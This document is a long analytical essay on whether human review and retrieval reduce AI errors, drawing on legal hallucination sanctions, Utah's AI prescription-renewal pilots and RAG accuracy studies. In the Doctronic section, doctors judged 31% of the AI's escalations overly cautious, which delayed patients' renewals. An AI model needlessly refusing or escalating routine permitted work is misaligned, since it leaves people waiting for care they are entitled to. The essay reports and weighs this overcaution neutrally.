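Review reduces errors only if the reviewer corrects more wrong answers than they spoil right ones. This requires *pd* to be greater than (1 − *p*)*f*, where *p* is the model's error rate, *d* is the share of wrong answers the reviewer corrects, and *f* is the share of right answers the reviewer spoils. Suppose a reviewer corrects 70% of wrong answers and spoils 1% of right ones. If the model is wrong 10% of the time, review lowers the error rate to 3.9%. If the model is wrong only 0.1% of the time, the same reviewer raises the error rate to about 1%. To reduce errors in the second case, a reviewer who corrects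 70% of wrong answers would have to spoil fewer than about seven in 10,000 right ones.

Reviewers could plausibly change correct answers to wrong ones in diagnosis, where an experienced doctor may sincerely disagree with a correct answer. This is much less of a worry when the reviewer is comparing an answer with a document. A pharmacist with the guideline open seldom has reason to change a correct 60 mg dose. The argument for reviewing every output is therefore stronger for retrieval systems, which have a source to check against, than for systems that offer an opinion. That argument also depends on the model's real error rate, which vendors such as Primer have not reliably established.

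### What court sanctions reveal about checking

An invented court case is about the easiest AI error to catch, because anyone can search for its name. If one appears in a filing, probably nobody looked it up. Sanctions for invented cases are therefore useful evidence of whether people review the output at all, not of how well review works.

Damien Charlotin, a French legal researcher, has compiled a public database of such cases since 2025. He includes decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on AI-invented material and, with some exceptions, excludes mere allegations. The database contained 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). A separate UK tracker, run by a barrister, reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October, according to *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations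 Tracker* (Lee, 2026).

Some of the people involved were the lawyers whom the rules rely on to check AI output. A Guardian report quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026) describes a senior crown prosecutor who cited an imaginary precedent, apparently from an AI response to an internet search. Two High Court judges called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory". Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) reports that a barrister in a $21 million dispute between two Nigerian oil companies built an argument on an AI-invented ruling. The IT company Labyrinth IT, citing the Law Gazette, reports that two senior solicitors signed off a letter without catching the error in it.

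The penalties vary widely. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports a $1,000 fine and a mandatory three-hour course. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* describes a California attorney who relied on fictitious cases in three filings. A federal judge barred the attorney from representing the plaintiffs in that case and ordered payment of up to $10,000 towards the other side's costs. The lawyers in these cases knew before they filed that they were responsible for their documents, but they still did not check them. A list of failures cannot show how many other lawyers did check because they knew they were responsible.

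The count has other limits. People representing themselves account for most of the US cases, according to a passage quoted by Willison, and they have neither a professional duty to check citations nor much training in it. Charlotin doesn't think the total is large, "all things considered". It is also growing more slowly, with 462 new cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin mostly credits better AI tools for the decline. If that is right, the decline doesn't show that lawyers are checking more carefully. Better tools may even make them less careful, since users have less reason to look up cases when a tool seldom invents them, and a court is less likely to notice a misread case than an invented one.

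People other than lawyers also skip the check. *‘Cognitive surrender’ fuels AI hallucinations* (Malinga, 2026) reports that South Africa withdrew its draft national AI policy after AI-generated references that could not be verified were discovered.

### Making review work

Supporters of review can fairly reply that these failures call for better review, and there is evidence that good review catches many errors. *For the record*, an article on software that writes up medical consultations, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. It also says that omissions are especially hard to spot, because the reviewer has to notice that something is missing.

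A second reader helps most when the two people work independently. If each misses 30% of errors, together they miss 9%. But if the second assumes that the first has read the document properly, the figure stays close to 30%. The letter that two senior solicitors approved shows that a second signature can add little. The AI Act's rule on biometric matches addresses this by requiring two people to verify the match separately.

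Firms can also require reviewers to make their own decision before they see the model's answer. *Trusting the Tool* reports that people rely less on a wrong recommendation when they work in this order. The pharmacist could write down both limits from the guideline before opening the model's answer. This would expose the missing kidney exception, which a reader who starts from the model's answer might never think of. But the pharmacist would already have answered the question, so the model would save hardly any time.

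A quicker form of review puts the source next to each claim and requires the reviewer to confirm that they match. *Trusting the Tool* summarises research suggesting that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task alone, and can otherwise increase it. A reviewer can check a quoted line about drug K in seconds, but may need an hour to check a claim that a long judgment supports an argument, and a busy lawyer is more likely to let that claim pass.

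Another approach is to direct reviewers' attention to doubtful cases. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested this with 72 physicians with AI training, who each assessed six cases alongside recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on benchmarks and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic-light color. Each rating was an average from three language models of different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the group that saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

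The result is encouraging, but the interval is wide. The physicians saw both cues together, so the trial can't separate their effects. A green light on a wrong answer could also do harm by discouraging the reviewer from checking it. This approach also depends on whether automatic filters can identify the doubtful claims well enough.

All of these measures take time. In simulations described in *For the record*, clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft note. Even at two minutes per answer, one pharmacist would spend six hours and 40 minutes, nearly a full shift, reviewing the hospital assistant's 200 daily answers.

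AI-drafted replies to patients can save very little time. NYU Tandon's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports a saving of about 20 seconds per message and cautions that reviewing the drafts may cancel it out. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), which followed 75 healthcare professionals from October 2023 to August 2024, found that they used only 19.4% of the drafts. Better models have probably improved on those figures since, but Burdick's advice about heavy editing still seems sound: if a doctor has to change three-quarters of a message, writing it from scratch may be quicker.

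Employers under pressure to recover that time can shorten the review until nobody can do it properly. A pharmacist with two minutes, the current guideline and the authority to reject an answer has a good chance of catching the old 80 mg limit, which an automatic grounding check would pass. With ten seconds and only the model's answer on the screen, the same pharmacist can catch little beyond an absurd dose. The hospital then has a signature on every answer and someone to blame, while the doctor has less reason to question the dose because a colleague has supposedly checked it.

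## The view that review can be withdrawn in stages, as in Utah's prescription pilot

A compromise is to have people review the model's work at first, record how often they reject it, and stop reviewing each type of task once rejections are rare enough. Hospitals similarly give junior doctors less supervision after watching them work. A hospital using a model might stop checking its answers about canteen hours after a month but keep checking doses for years.

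Utah is testing this idea on real patients in a pilot, announced in January 2026, in which an AI system from the startup Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) calls it the first state-approved programme in the country to let an AI take part legally in decisions about renewals. State law normally reserves these decisions for licensed professionals, but Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (the AI office) can waive rules for one company for up to 12 months at a time if the relevant regulator agrees.

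Zach Boyd, director of the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, acknowledges in Fierce Healthcare's *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program* that the legal lines between medical roles are "kind of sacred", but says the commerce department, which includes his office, redraws such lines all the time. The office's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives the principle for redrawing them: pilots leave supervision "on evidence, not on schedule", and the office wants more evidence where a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo.

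### From pill bottle to pharmacy

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title, describes how the system handles a request. The patient first proves their identity. According to Healthesystems' *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Pilot* (2026), patients do this by uploading an ID and a selfie, and the service costs $4. The patient then photographs the pill bottle or an old label, and software reads the drug and dose and checks the name against the ID. The system then looks the patient up in Surescripts, a national database of pharmacy records. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, it passes the case to a doctor.

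If the records match, a chatbot asks the patient what the drug is for, whether it is working and whether it has caused side effects. It also asks about allergies, other medicines and supplements, recent changes in health, and any laboratory tests the patient should have had. The system compares the answers with clinical guidelines and either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or abstains by escalating the case to a doctor. It can't start a new drug or change a dose. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI and can send it back to a doctor.

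The system can only renew drugs on an approved list, which had 192 entries at the start. The list works like a fixed-rule filter because it applies no matter how persuasive the patient is or how high the model's confidence is. It excludes controlled substances, which are drugs restricted by law because people may abuse them. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) says the list also excludes injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The last exclusion seems incomplete, since the memo also calls for Doctronic to have laboratory results on file for patients who take the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban or the diuretic chlorthalidone.

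### What Doctronic has disclosed about the model

Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) describes Doctronic's system as based on a large language model. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy agreement calls it a "multi-agent" system, in which several AI components share the work, but doesn't name the underlying model. The agreement also doesn't make clear whether the system retrieves guideline text for each request or relies on what the model learned in training. The Surescripts lookup is retrieval in a loose sense, since the system fetches a patient's record before deciding.

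In the agreement, Doctronic promises several output filters: real-time monitoring for responses that depart from medical guidelines, alerts for dangerous drug interactions, and a language model that judges every conversation with a patient. The agreement gives no recall or false-alarm rate for any of these, and it doesn't specify whether the model can block a bad renewal or only flags it later.

The pilot can test whether a complete system does one job well, but it can't show how much retrieval or filtering contributed. The job is also easier than the hospital assistant's, because a doctor has already chosen the drug and the dose, and the AI can hand over any case that looks difficult. Success would be weak evidence that a model can answer open questions about drug K without review.

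The pilot illustrates a problem that better reading would not solve, which is that the sources can lack a fact the AI needs. In the drug K example, the doctor hadn't mentioned the patient's kidney disease. Similarly, the pharmacy record Doctronic relies on shows which drugs a patient collected but not what has happened to the patient since. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy memo lists what a full health record might add, including recent kidney tests, a new pregnancy, or a hospital's decision to stop the drug. It also warns that patients may not volunteer a new diagnosis of kidney disease. If they don't, the AI can reason perfectly from its sources and still renew a drug that has become dangerous, and a filter that compares the decision with those sources will pass it.

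The AI office considered requiring access to full records, but instead recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or accept a free remote appointment, and note why any refuse. Part of its argument was that ordinary renewals often rest on just as little information. Clinicians approve batches of requests with limited review, and pharmacists in most states, including Utah, can issue emergency refills from the dispensing history alone. The comparison is reasonable, but the office concedes in the memo that a patient's recent history matters most in long-term illness, which is what Doctronic's patients have.

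### Three phases with no published pass mark

Under the original agreement, a Utah doctor reviews each renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, the AI sends renewals directly and doctors review every decision afterwards. After that, doctors review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. Human review in the strict sense, where a doctor checks a renewal before it is sent, therefore ends after the first 250 patients.

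The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure before moving to the next phase. In phase one, it must measure the share of requests the AI approves, how often doctors agree with it, and how often the prescription reaches the pharmacy. Phase two adds how often patients and pharmacists ask for a doctor, and phase three adds patient satisfaction and speed. The agreement sets no threshold that Doctronic must meet on any of these measures. Some could improve without the system becoming safer, since a more lenient AI would approve more requests and probably please more patients.

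Utah has since tightened one condition. According to the FAQ from its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, each group of medications now advances separately, after doctors review 250 prescriptions in that group and only if the office approves. This is an improvement, because 250 uneventful renewals of allergy tablets would be poor evidence about blood thinners. If the groups match the nine drug classes in the agreement, doctors would have to review at least 2,250 prescriptions before the whole list reached phase two. Whether that many reviews could reveal rare but serious errors is a separate statistical question.

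The agreement also allows the system to change while the state is evaluating it. Doctronic promises regular updates and "feedback loops", but no clause restarts the count after an update, so a company could complete phase one with one version and then run another without review. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports a related warning from Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, about "scope creep", in which vendors change a tool after its adoption with less scrutiny than it first received.

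### Results from phase one

Before the launch, Doctronic offered evidence from a company study of 500 urgent-care video and chat consultations, which the agreement summarises. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan was consistent with the clinician's in 99.2%. The study didn't test prescription renewals, and both of Doctronic's founders were among its authors.

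About three months after the launch, the state reported on the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page that the pilot was still in phase one and that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated none of the cases where its doctors disagreed with the AI above "minor-to-moderate" risk. Outside testers who tried to make the system misbehave had found possible vulnerabilities, although the office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users much less likely. The office had no robust evidence of benefits yet.

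In May the state published results for the first five months. TechTarget reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. The reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 9%. A second doctor reviewed the disputed cases and agreed with the AI's recommendation in most of them. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that at least one of the two doctors approved the renewal in 97% of cases.

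The 97% figure is biased upward because the second doctor looked only at cases in which the first had objected, which could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. Had the second doctor also checked the approved cases, they might have found renewals that the first should have stopped. Even by this measure, neither doctor was satisfied with about 3% of recommended renewals, or 30 in every 1,000. Most of those patients would probably have come to no harm, given how Doctronic rated the disagreements, but without review all 30 would have received the drug before anyone asked for the missing information.

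The doctors also judged each case on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient's kidney disease never came up in the chat, the doctor might not have known about it, and the case would count as an agreement. The reviewers worked for Doctronic, and Fierce Healthcare describes the sample as small. Automation bias could have raised the agreement rate further.

Doctors disagree among themselves, so 100% agreement with the AI would be an unreasonable target. Utah's AI office reports in *Healthcare AI*, a slide presentation for the medical board, that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. The office has begun an independent evaluation to check Doctronic's figures, and this should be more informative than the company's own reviews.

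Seven months into the pilot, Doctronic was still in phase one. The state's FAQ, as of late November 2026, explains how the company could reach phase two but does not report that it has. The agreement's first year ended in October, and the FAQ says the AI office decides whether to continue it but doesn't report a decision. The published results therefore cover only renewals that a doctor approved first, and can't yet show what happens when review stops.

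### The doctors' objections

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical board called for the pilot's immediate suspension. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it learned of the system only after launch. It argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical judgement, and that patients who don't receive that judgement may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The board's chair, Alan Smith, speaking personally in ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), described the state's message as "you don’t have a say in it".

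The state refused to suspend the pilot. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), sent the next day, officials replied that the system was already operating at the standard of care because medical professionals had vetted it before launch and a doctor was reviewing every renewal. That answers the objection to phase one, but it can't justify phase two, when renewals no longer need a doctor's prior approval. For the later phases, the state relies on its monthly reports and its power to change or cancel the pilot. It has also set up a joint working group with the board and removed butalbital and the heart-rhythm drug flecainide from the pilot's drug list.

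National medical organisations raised similar concerns. According to Medical Economics (2026), the American Medical Association was among the groups that urged caution and wanted clinicians to stay central to prescribing. The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine doctors, argued in June that agreement rates alone don't establish that a tool is safe to use independently. It asked for independent, peer-reviewed evidence on whether the AI misses important problems and wrongly approves or refuses refills, and urged the board to oppose automatic renewals until such evidence exists.

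The college doesn't reject staged withdrawal outright, but it says the evidence for each stage must come from outside the company and must measure harm as well as agreement. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, also accepts AI prescribing in principle but wants standards comparable to a doctor's training and licensing. The AI office is considering a similar approach for the long term. Its slides mention a "digital residency", in which the state would monitor an AI much as hospitals supervise newly qualified doctors.

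Critics also asked who is responsible for mistakes. Every renewal carries the name of a doctor who works with Doctronic, even if no doctor has seen it. In its FAQ, the state says the licensing standards for responsible professionals are "untouched". But under the agreement, it won't discipline doctors merely because they are the named prescribers on AI-handled renewals. Patients keep their right to sue, although Doctronic claimed in its terms of service that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months' fees. In May the AI office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals under the pilot.

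### The harm of missed refills

Doctronic and the state argue that caution can also hurt patients by delaying their medicine. The AI office's memo cites estimates that not taking medicines as prescribed is associated with about 125,000 US deaths a year and $100 billion to $300 billion in avoidable healthcare spending. A patient whose blood pressure tablets run out on a Friday may go days without them, and one without a regular doctor may wait weeks for an appointment. An AI that renews prescriptions in minutes could prevent some of that harm, so a fair comparison has to count patients harmed by delays as well as those harmed by bad renewals.

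The size of the benefit is much less certain than those totals suggest. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that about 30% of the problem comes from friction in getting a prescription, but Pavelle's examples include patients who can't afford the medicine, and automatic renewal won't help them. Drug Topics (2026) reports another doubt, that patients have to request the renewal themselves. Many won't realise they have run out until the pharmacy tells them, and the pharmacy may then contact their usual doctor anyway. Utah's emergency refills, which the AI office cites as a precedent for renewing with limited information, already cover some urgent cases.

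Faster renewals may also let other health problems go unnoticed. Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) notes that doctors use an expiring prescription to bring patients in for a check-up, which may uncover such problems. Doctronic's agreement reduces this risk by limiting the number of renewals before a patient must see a clinician.

So far in the pilot, doctors have considered 31% of the AI's escalations overly cautious, or about 9% of all requests. Those patients still got a doctor's decision, so the main drawbacks were delay and extra staff time. The AI office called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system and said it wasn't rushing to reduce it. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. Tuning would save time, but it would also change the balance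 doctors have just measured between missed problems and needless escalations.

### Acne prescriptions and other new pilots

Utah has now gone beyond renewals. In October 2026, Bruce reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that the state had approved an AI from Nolla Health to write first prescriptions for acne. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) explains that the app uses photographs of the face and structured clinical data to choose only from preapproved treatments.

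The app prescribes only creams and other skin treatments, and only to adults. Fixed rules block or escalate severe cases and patients who are pregnant or breastfeeding. These restrictions limit the damage a wrong answer can do, whichever model the app uses. They can't ensure that the diagnosis is right, for instance if a patient has a rash that only looks like acne.

Nolla and Legion Health, whose AI renews psychiatric prescriptions, both have numerical pass marks. Legion's figures come from the Utah Department of Commerce, and Nolla's come from the AI office's FAQ and ASCO AI in Oncology.

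| Pilot | A doctor approves each prescription first | Doctors review afterwards | Agreement needed to advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | 250 prescriptions per medication group | Every decision for the next 1,000 patients | No published figure |
| Legion Health | 250 requests | The next 1,000 requests | Over 98%, then over 99% |
| Nolla Health | 100 patients | The next 500 patients | At least 95%, with no missed hard stops |

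Doctronic's early results would fail Legion's first test, even counting the second doctor's opinion. Nolla's 95% threshold looks easy to meet, because the company reported before the pilot that clinicians agreed with over 96% of its recommendations. The ban on missed hard stops is a better safeguard. A hard stop is a condition, such as pregnancy, that must halt the AI, and missing one matters more than several disagreements about which cream to use.

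Published accounts of Nolla's review differ. ASCO AI in Oncology describes approval by one doctor in the first stage and daily checks in the second, while the FAQ specifies two independent doctors and then weekly checks. The FAQ also requires the company to report any severe adverse event within 24 hours and return to full human review. Staged withdrawal needs an automatic return of this kind, which Doctronic's original agreement lacks.

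In further pilots, August AI will renew routine prescriptions and Expect Fitness will design pelvic floor exercise programmes, though neither pilot had started by 8 October. The AI office's slides mention about 40 more proposals, so the pass marks the office accepts now may become precedents.

Utah can waive only its own laws. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Nolla's app may count as a medical device, which could require permission from the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Doctronic's executives wouldn't tell ABC News whether they had sought such permission. According to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene in the refill programme, so the state largely decides when doctors can stop checking Doctronic's renewals.

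## Does retrieval remove errors of comprehension?

Utah's pilot does not show whether retrieval stops a model from misreading its sources. In tests run between 2024 and 2026, systems still gave wrong answers after finding the right source. This supports the common criticism that retrieval leaves basic errors in answers. The same criticism says retrieval makes answers more coherent, which is misleading because models already wrote fluently without it. Retrieval mainly affects accuracy, which it often improves a great deal.

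### What perfect search would leave behind

Let *c* be the share of questions for which the necessary passage reaches the model. Let *e* be the model's error rate when it has that passage, and *m* its error rate when it doesn't. If the documents themselves are correct, the overall error rate is

$$ce+(1-c)m$$

Suppose the hospital's search finds the right passage for 90% of questions, and the model answers wrongly 2% of the time with the passage and 40% of the time without it. The overall error rate is then 5.8%, and failed searches account for about two-thirds of it. Perfect search would lower the rate to 2%, and the remaining mistakes would be comprehension errors, which better search can't fix.

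Retrieval also gives the model more text to misread, so it can reduce the total number of errors while increasing the share that are misreadings.

### Accuracy with and without documents

*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (Do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) compared systems with and without retrieval in August 2026. Three commercial retrieval products, from OpenAI, Google and CustomGPT.ai, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with no documents each answered 1,000 short factual questions three times. The three products searched the same 1,000 web documents, one collected for each question. Three models from different companies graded the answers without knowing which system had written them.

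GPT-5.4 alone answered about 56% of the questions wrongly, while the three products answered only 2% to 3% wrongly. The effect of adding documents is clearest in OpenAI's product, which also ran on GPT-5.4 and raised the share of correct answers from 28.6% to 94.8%. All three researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, which is a reason for caution, but their company's product gave the fewest correct answers of the three, and they released the full logs for others to check.

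These questions suited retrieval unusually well because they asked for obscure facts with a single short answer, like the birthdays that models tend to guess, and the collection contained a document chosen for each question. Retrieval helps less when the model already knows the subject.

*RAG-Stress* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 systems on several sets of questions, including 1,000 from English-language medical licensing exams. On the medical questions, seven large models averaged 88% correct without documents and 90% to 91%, depending on the instructions, with a passage supporting the right answer. Four much smaller models improved from 59% to about 80%.

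The averages hide differences between models. GPT-5.6 improved from 91% to about 96%, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell from 89% to between 84% and 86%, even though it received a passage supporting the correct answer. Zhou and colleagues don't report margins of error for these figures, so small differences may be noise. Still, a relevant passage doesn't seem to help every model that already answers most questions correctly without one.

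### The Stanford study of legal research tools

Court rulings are easier to misread than short answers about obscure facts, because a judgment typically describes what each side argued and what lower courts decided before it reaches its own conclusion. In spring 2024, Magesh and colleagues tested how well retrieval tools handled such rulings, and they published the final version of their study in 2025. The products have changed since the tests, so the error rates are out of date, but the study is still useful because it examined individual mistakes closely.

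The researchers wrote or collected 202 legal questions and registered them publicly on 22 March 2024, before testing, so that they couldn't later pick questions that made the tools look bad. Eighty were general research questions, some from practice bar exams. Seventy concerned particular jurisdictions or recent changes in the law, 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false assumption that a good answer would correct.

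Magesh and colleagues put the questions to Lexis+ AI and to two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. The Practical Law tool searched only articles written by the company's lawyers, while the others searched cases and statutes too. For comparison, the researchers tested GPT-4 without giving it any documents.

People with legal expertise graded each answer by hand, first for correctness and then for its use of sources. For example, an answer might correctly state that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage. It is grounded if it cites *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the case that established the right, "misgrounded" if it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, which is about police questioning, and ungrounded if it cites nothing.

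An answer counted as hallucinated if it was incorrect or misgrounded. Refusals and ungrounded answers counted as incomplete, and only answers that were correct and grounded counted as accurate. A fourth person, who hadn't seen the original grades, regraded 48 of the answers and agreed with the original grade on 85.4% of them.

"Grounded" here requires more than support from the retrieved text. A tool that accurately summarised an overruled case would be misgrounded, even though it had made no comprehension error. The headline error rates therefore combine comprehension errors with failed searches and outdated sources. Magesh and colleagues also classified the likely causes of each hallucinated answer, which helps to separate these problems.

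| | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate answers | 65% | 42% | About 20% |
| Incomplete answers | 18% | 25% | 62% |
| Hallucinated answers | 17% | 33% | 17% |
| Hallucinations involving poor search | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Hallucinations involving an inapplicable source | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Hallucinations involving a reasoning error | 28% | 61% | 49% |

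The causes overlap, so they don't add up to 100%. Reasoning errors are the closest match to comprehension errors, because the tool typically had a relevant source and drew the wrong conclusion from it. They contributed to hallucinated answers on about 20% of all questions put to Westlaw's tool, compared with 8% for Ask Practical Law AI and 5% for Lexis+ AI. These figures are rough because the researchers could see which documents each tool had retrieved, but not exactly which passages the model received.

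All three tools hallucinated less than GPT-4. *AI on Trial* (2024), an account of the study by Stanford's AI institute, HAI, calls this a substantial improvement. But Westlaw's tool and Ask Practical Law AI achieved it partly by answering fewer questions, and their direct answers were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's. The comparison was also slightly unfair to GPT-4, because its prompt included an instruction not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which discouraged it from abstaining.

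### How the tools misread rulings

Some of the mistakes turned a court's holding into its opposite. For example, Westlaw's tool cited a Supreme Court case, *Robers v. United States*, to support the claim that when a lender takes possession of the collateral for a fraudulent loan, this counts as the return of part of the money.

Other answers confused who had done what. According to Westlaw's tool, a court had recognised players' full intellectual property rights in what they created in the online game Second Life. In the passage it cited, the court was only describing an announcement by Linden, the defendant, which ran the game. Bohannon's example about British and Ukrainian forces involved the same kind of error.

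Ask Practical Law AI made a mistake much like leaving out drug K's kidney exception. Its source stated that federal law bans people under domestic violence restraining orders from possessing guns, but that the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, had held the ban unconstitutional. When asked about the Fifth Circuit, the tool gave the general rule, answering that such people could be barred from buying a gun, and left out the exception that answered the question.

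Lexis+ AI made a similar mistake about a Missouri law against sleeping on state-owned land. It described the law as in force but cited a case in which the state's supreme court had struck the law down.

Some failures began with the search. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it gave a real case by a different judge. The researchers suspect that the search matched the word "judge" and the plaintiff's name, William Luther. The model compounded the error by presenting the case as an answer, so better search alone might not have prevented it.

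A safeguard may also have made some of Westlaw's errors harder to find. Westlaw's tool sometimes relied on an overruled case without citing it. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software added citations after the model had written its answer and left out any case that Westlaw's database had flagged as bad law. If so, a reader of the false statement would not see the flagged citation that could have warned them.

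### Objections to the study, and a newer case

Thomson Reuters replied that its own tests had found a lower hallucination rate, according to a 2024 report quoted in LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026). It also offered to work with Stanford on benchmarks for legal AI. The company may well be right about its rate, since Magesh and colleagues chose difficult questions and don't present their figures as an estimate for everyday use. But it didn't publish its tests. It had turned down three requests for access to Westlaw's tool, and granted access only after the first results came out.

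Longer answers could explain some of the gap between products. Answers from Westlaw's tool averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, so they had more chances to include a false statement. The grading may also have missed omissions, because an accurate answer could count as correct without fully addressing the question.

LLRX, a legal research and technology website, cautions that the study tested older versions of the products. But it also describes a newer case, *United States v. Farris*, which a federal appeals court decided in April 2026. A lawyer had filed a brief prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel, apparently after August 2025. The brief cited real cases but contained false quotations and misleading arguments. The court held that citing real cases did not excuse the lawyer, who had left staff to check the AI's work.

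One brief isn't enough to estimate how often CoCounsel makes such mistakes, and LLRX's account doesn't trace each false quotation to a step in the software. But the incident does show that a product with access to a legal database could still contribute to this kind of error more than a year after the Stanford tests.

### RAND's six grades of truth

Much professional reading depends on judging how strongly a source supports a claim. A policy report may state a finding outright, imply it, or support only part of it. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Abilities to Process and Understand Technical Policy Reports* (2026), Abdurahaman, Puri and colleagues at the nonprofit research institute RAND tested whether models could tell such cases apart. Their systems sorted claims about the reports into six grades of truthfulness and chose the right grade only 48% to 54% of the time.

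Pascal's *The Mirage of Grounded AI*, a summary of RAND's report, gives more detail but should be read with some caution because ChatGPT wrote it. It lists the grades as explicitly true, true by inference, partly true, contradicted by the source, unsupported by the source, and subject to differing positions in the source. The test used 240 claims about 14 RAND reports, and 16 experts checked the claims and grades.

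According to the same summary, RAND tested three ways of supplying the documents. Ordinary retrieval scored 48%. GraphRAG, which organises the documents into a network of linked people, places and ideas before searching them, scored 54%. A long-context system, which puts far more of the source text into the prompt than a few selected passages, scored 53%.

With only 240 claims, these differences could be due to chance. The long-context score is the most informative about misreading. If poor search had caused most of the errors, a system that received much more of the text should have done far better. The long-context system gained only about five points over ordinary retrieval, which suggests that many of the errors came from misreading the text. The evidence isn't conclusive, since a model can also overlook a sentence in the middle of a long document.

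When RAND reduced the task to true or false, the scores rose to between 75% and 80%, so about half of the errors involved the right verdict but the wrong grade. Whether this matters depends on the job. A reader who wants to know roughly what a report found may not care whether it stated or implied a conclusion. But a "partly true" statement can contain a serious mistake, such as leaving out drug K's kidney exception.

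One claim in the test, about stress among teachers, was that several outcomes, including "difficulty coping", had all increased by a statistically significant amount. The expert graded the claim partly true because the report didn't describe the increase in difficulty coping as significant, but GraphRAG graded it true. A busy policy analyst could easily make the same mistake, and RAND's published summary includes no score for analysts doing the same task.

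No second expert independently graded the benchmark's claims, so some of the apparent errors may be reasonable disagreements about where "partly true" begins. RAND tested baseline systems and recommends trying newer reasoning models, which might do considerably better. Because every system had access to the reports, the test measures how much still goes wrong with retrieval, but not how much retrieval helped.

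### When the documents don't contain the answer

Search can fail even when it works as designed, because the collection may not contain the answer. A careful system should then abstain. Do Rosario and colleagues could test this because 18 of the 1,000 documents they had collected lacked the fact in question. They left the gaps in place and called the affected questions "canaries". Any answer to a canary counted as a violation, even if true, because the model could not have found it in the documents.

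Each product was given 18 canaries three times each, for 54 chances to abstain. CustomGPT.ai's product answered 9 times, OpenAI's 12 and Google's 53. Google's and OpenAI's products had both been told to decline when the documents lacked the answer. CustomGPT.ai's had not, because its platform doesn't accept such an instruction with each question, yet it abstained most often. The difference between the CustomGPT.ai and OpenAI products is too small to mean much with so few canaries.

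Google's product got 33 of its 53 canary answers right from what the model had learned in training. The other 20 were wrong, so it gave a false answer in 37% of the canary trials. When the collection did contain the answer, it was wrong only 2.4% of the time. These rates are close to the invented rates in the hospital example and suggest that gaps in a document collection can cause a large share of errors even if few questions depend on the missing material. Results could be worse with a hospital's private guidelines, since a model can't have learned them in training.

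The usual way of scoring such products hides the problem. By simple accuracy, Google's product came first of the three, with 96.8% of its answers correct, because it almost never abstained. Do Rosario and colleagues therefore also used a score that penalises errors:

$$Q=P(\text{correct})-4P(\text{wrong})$$

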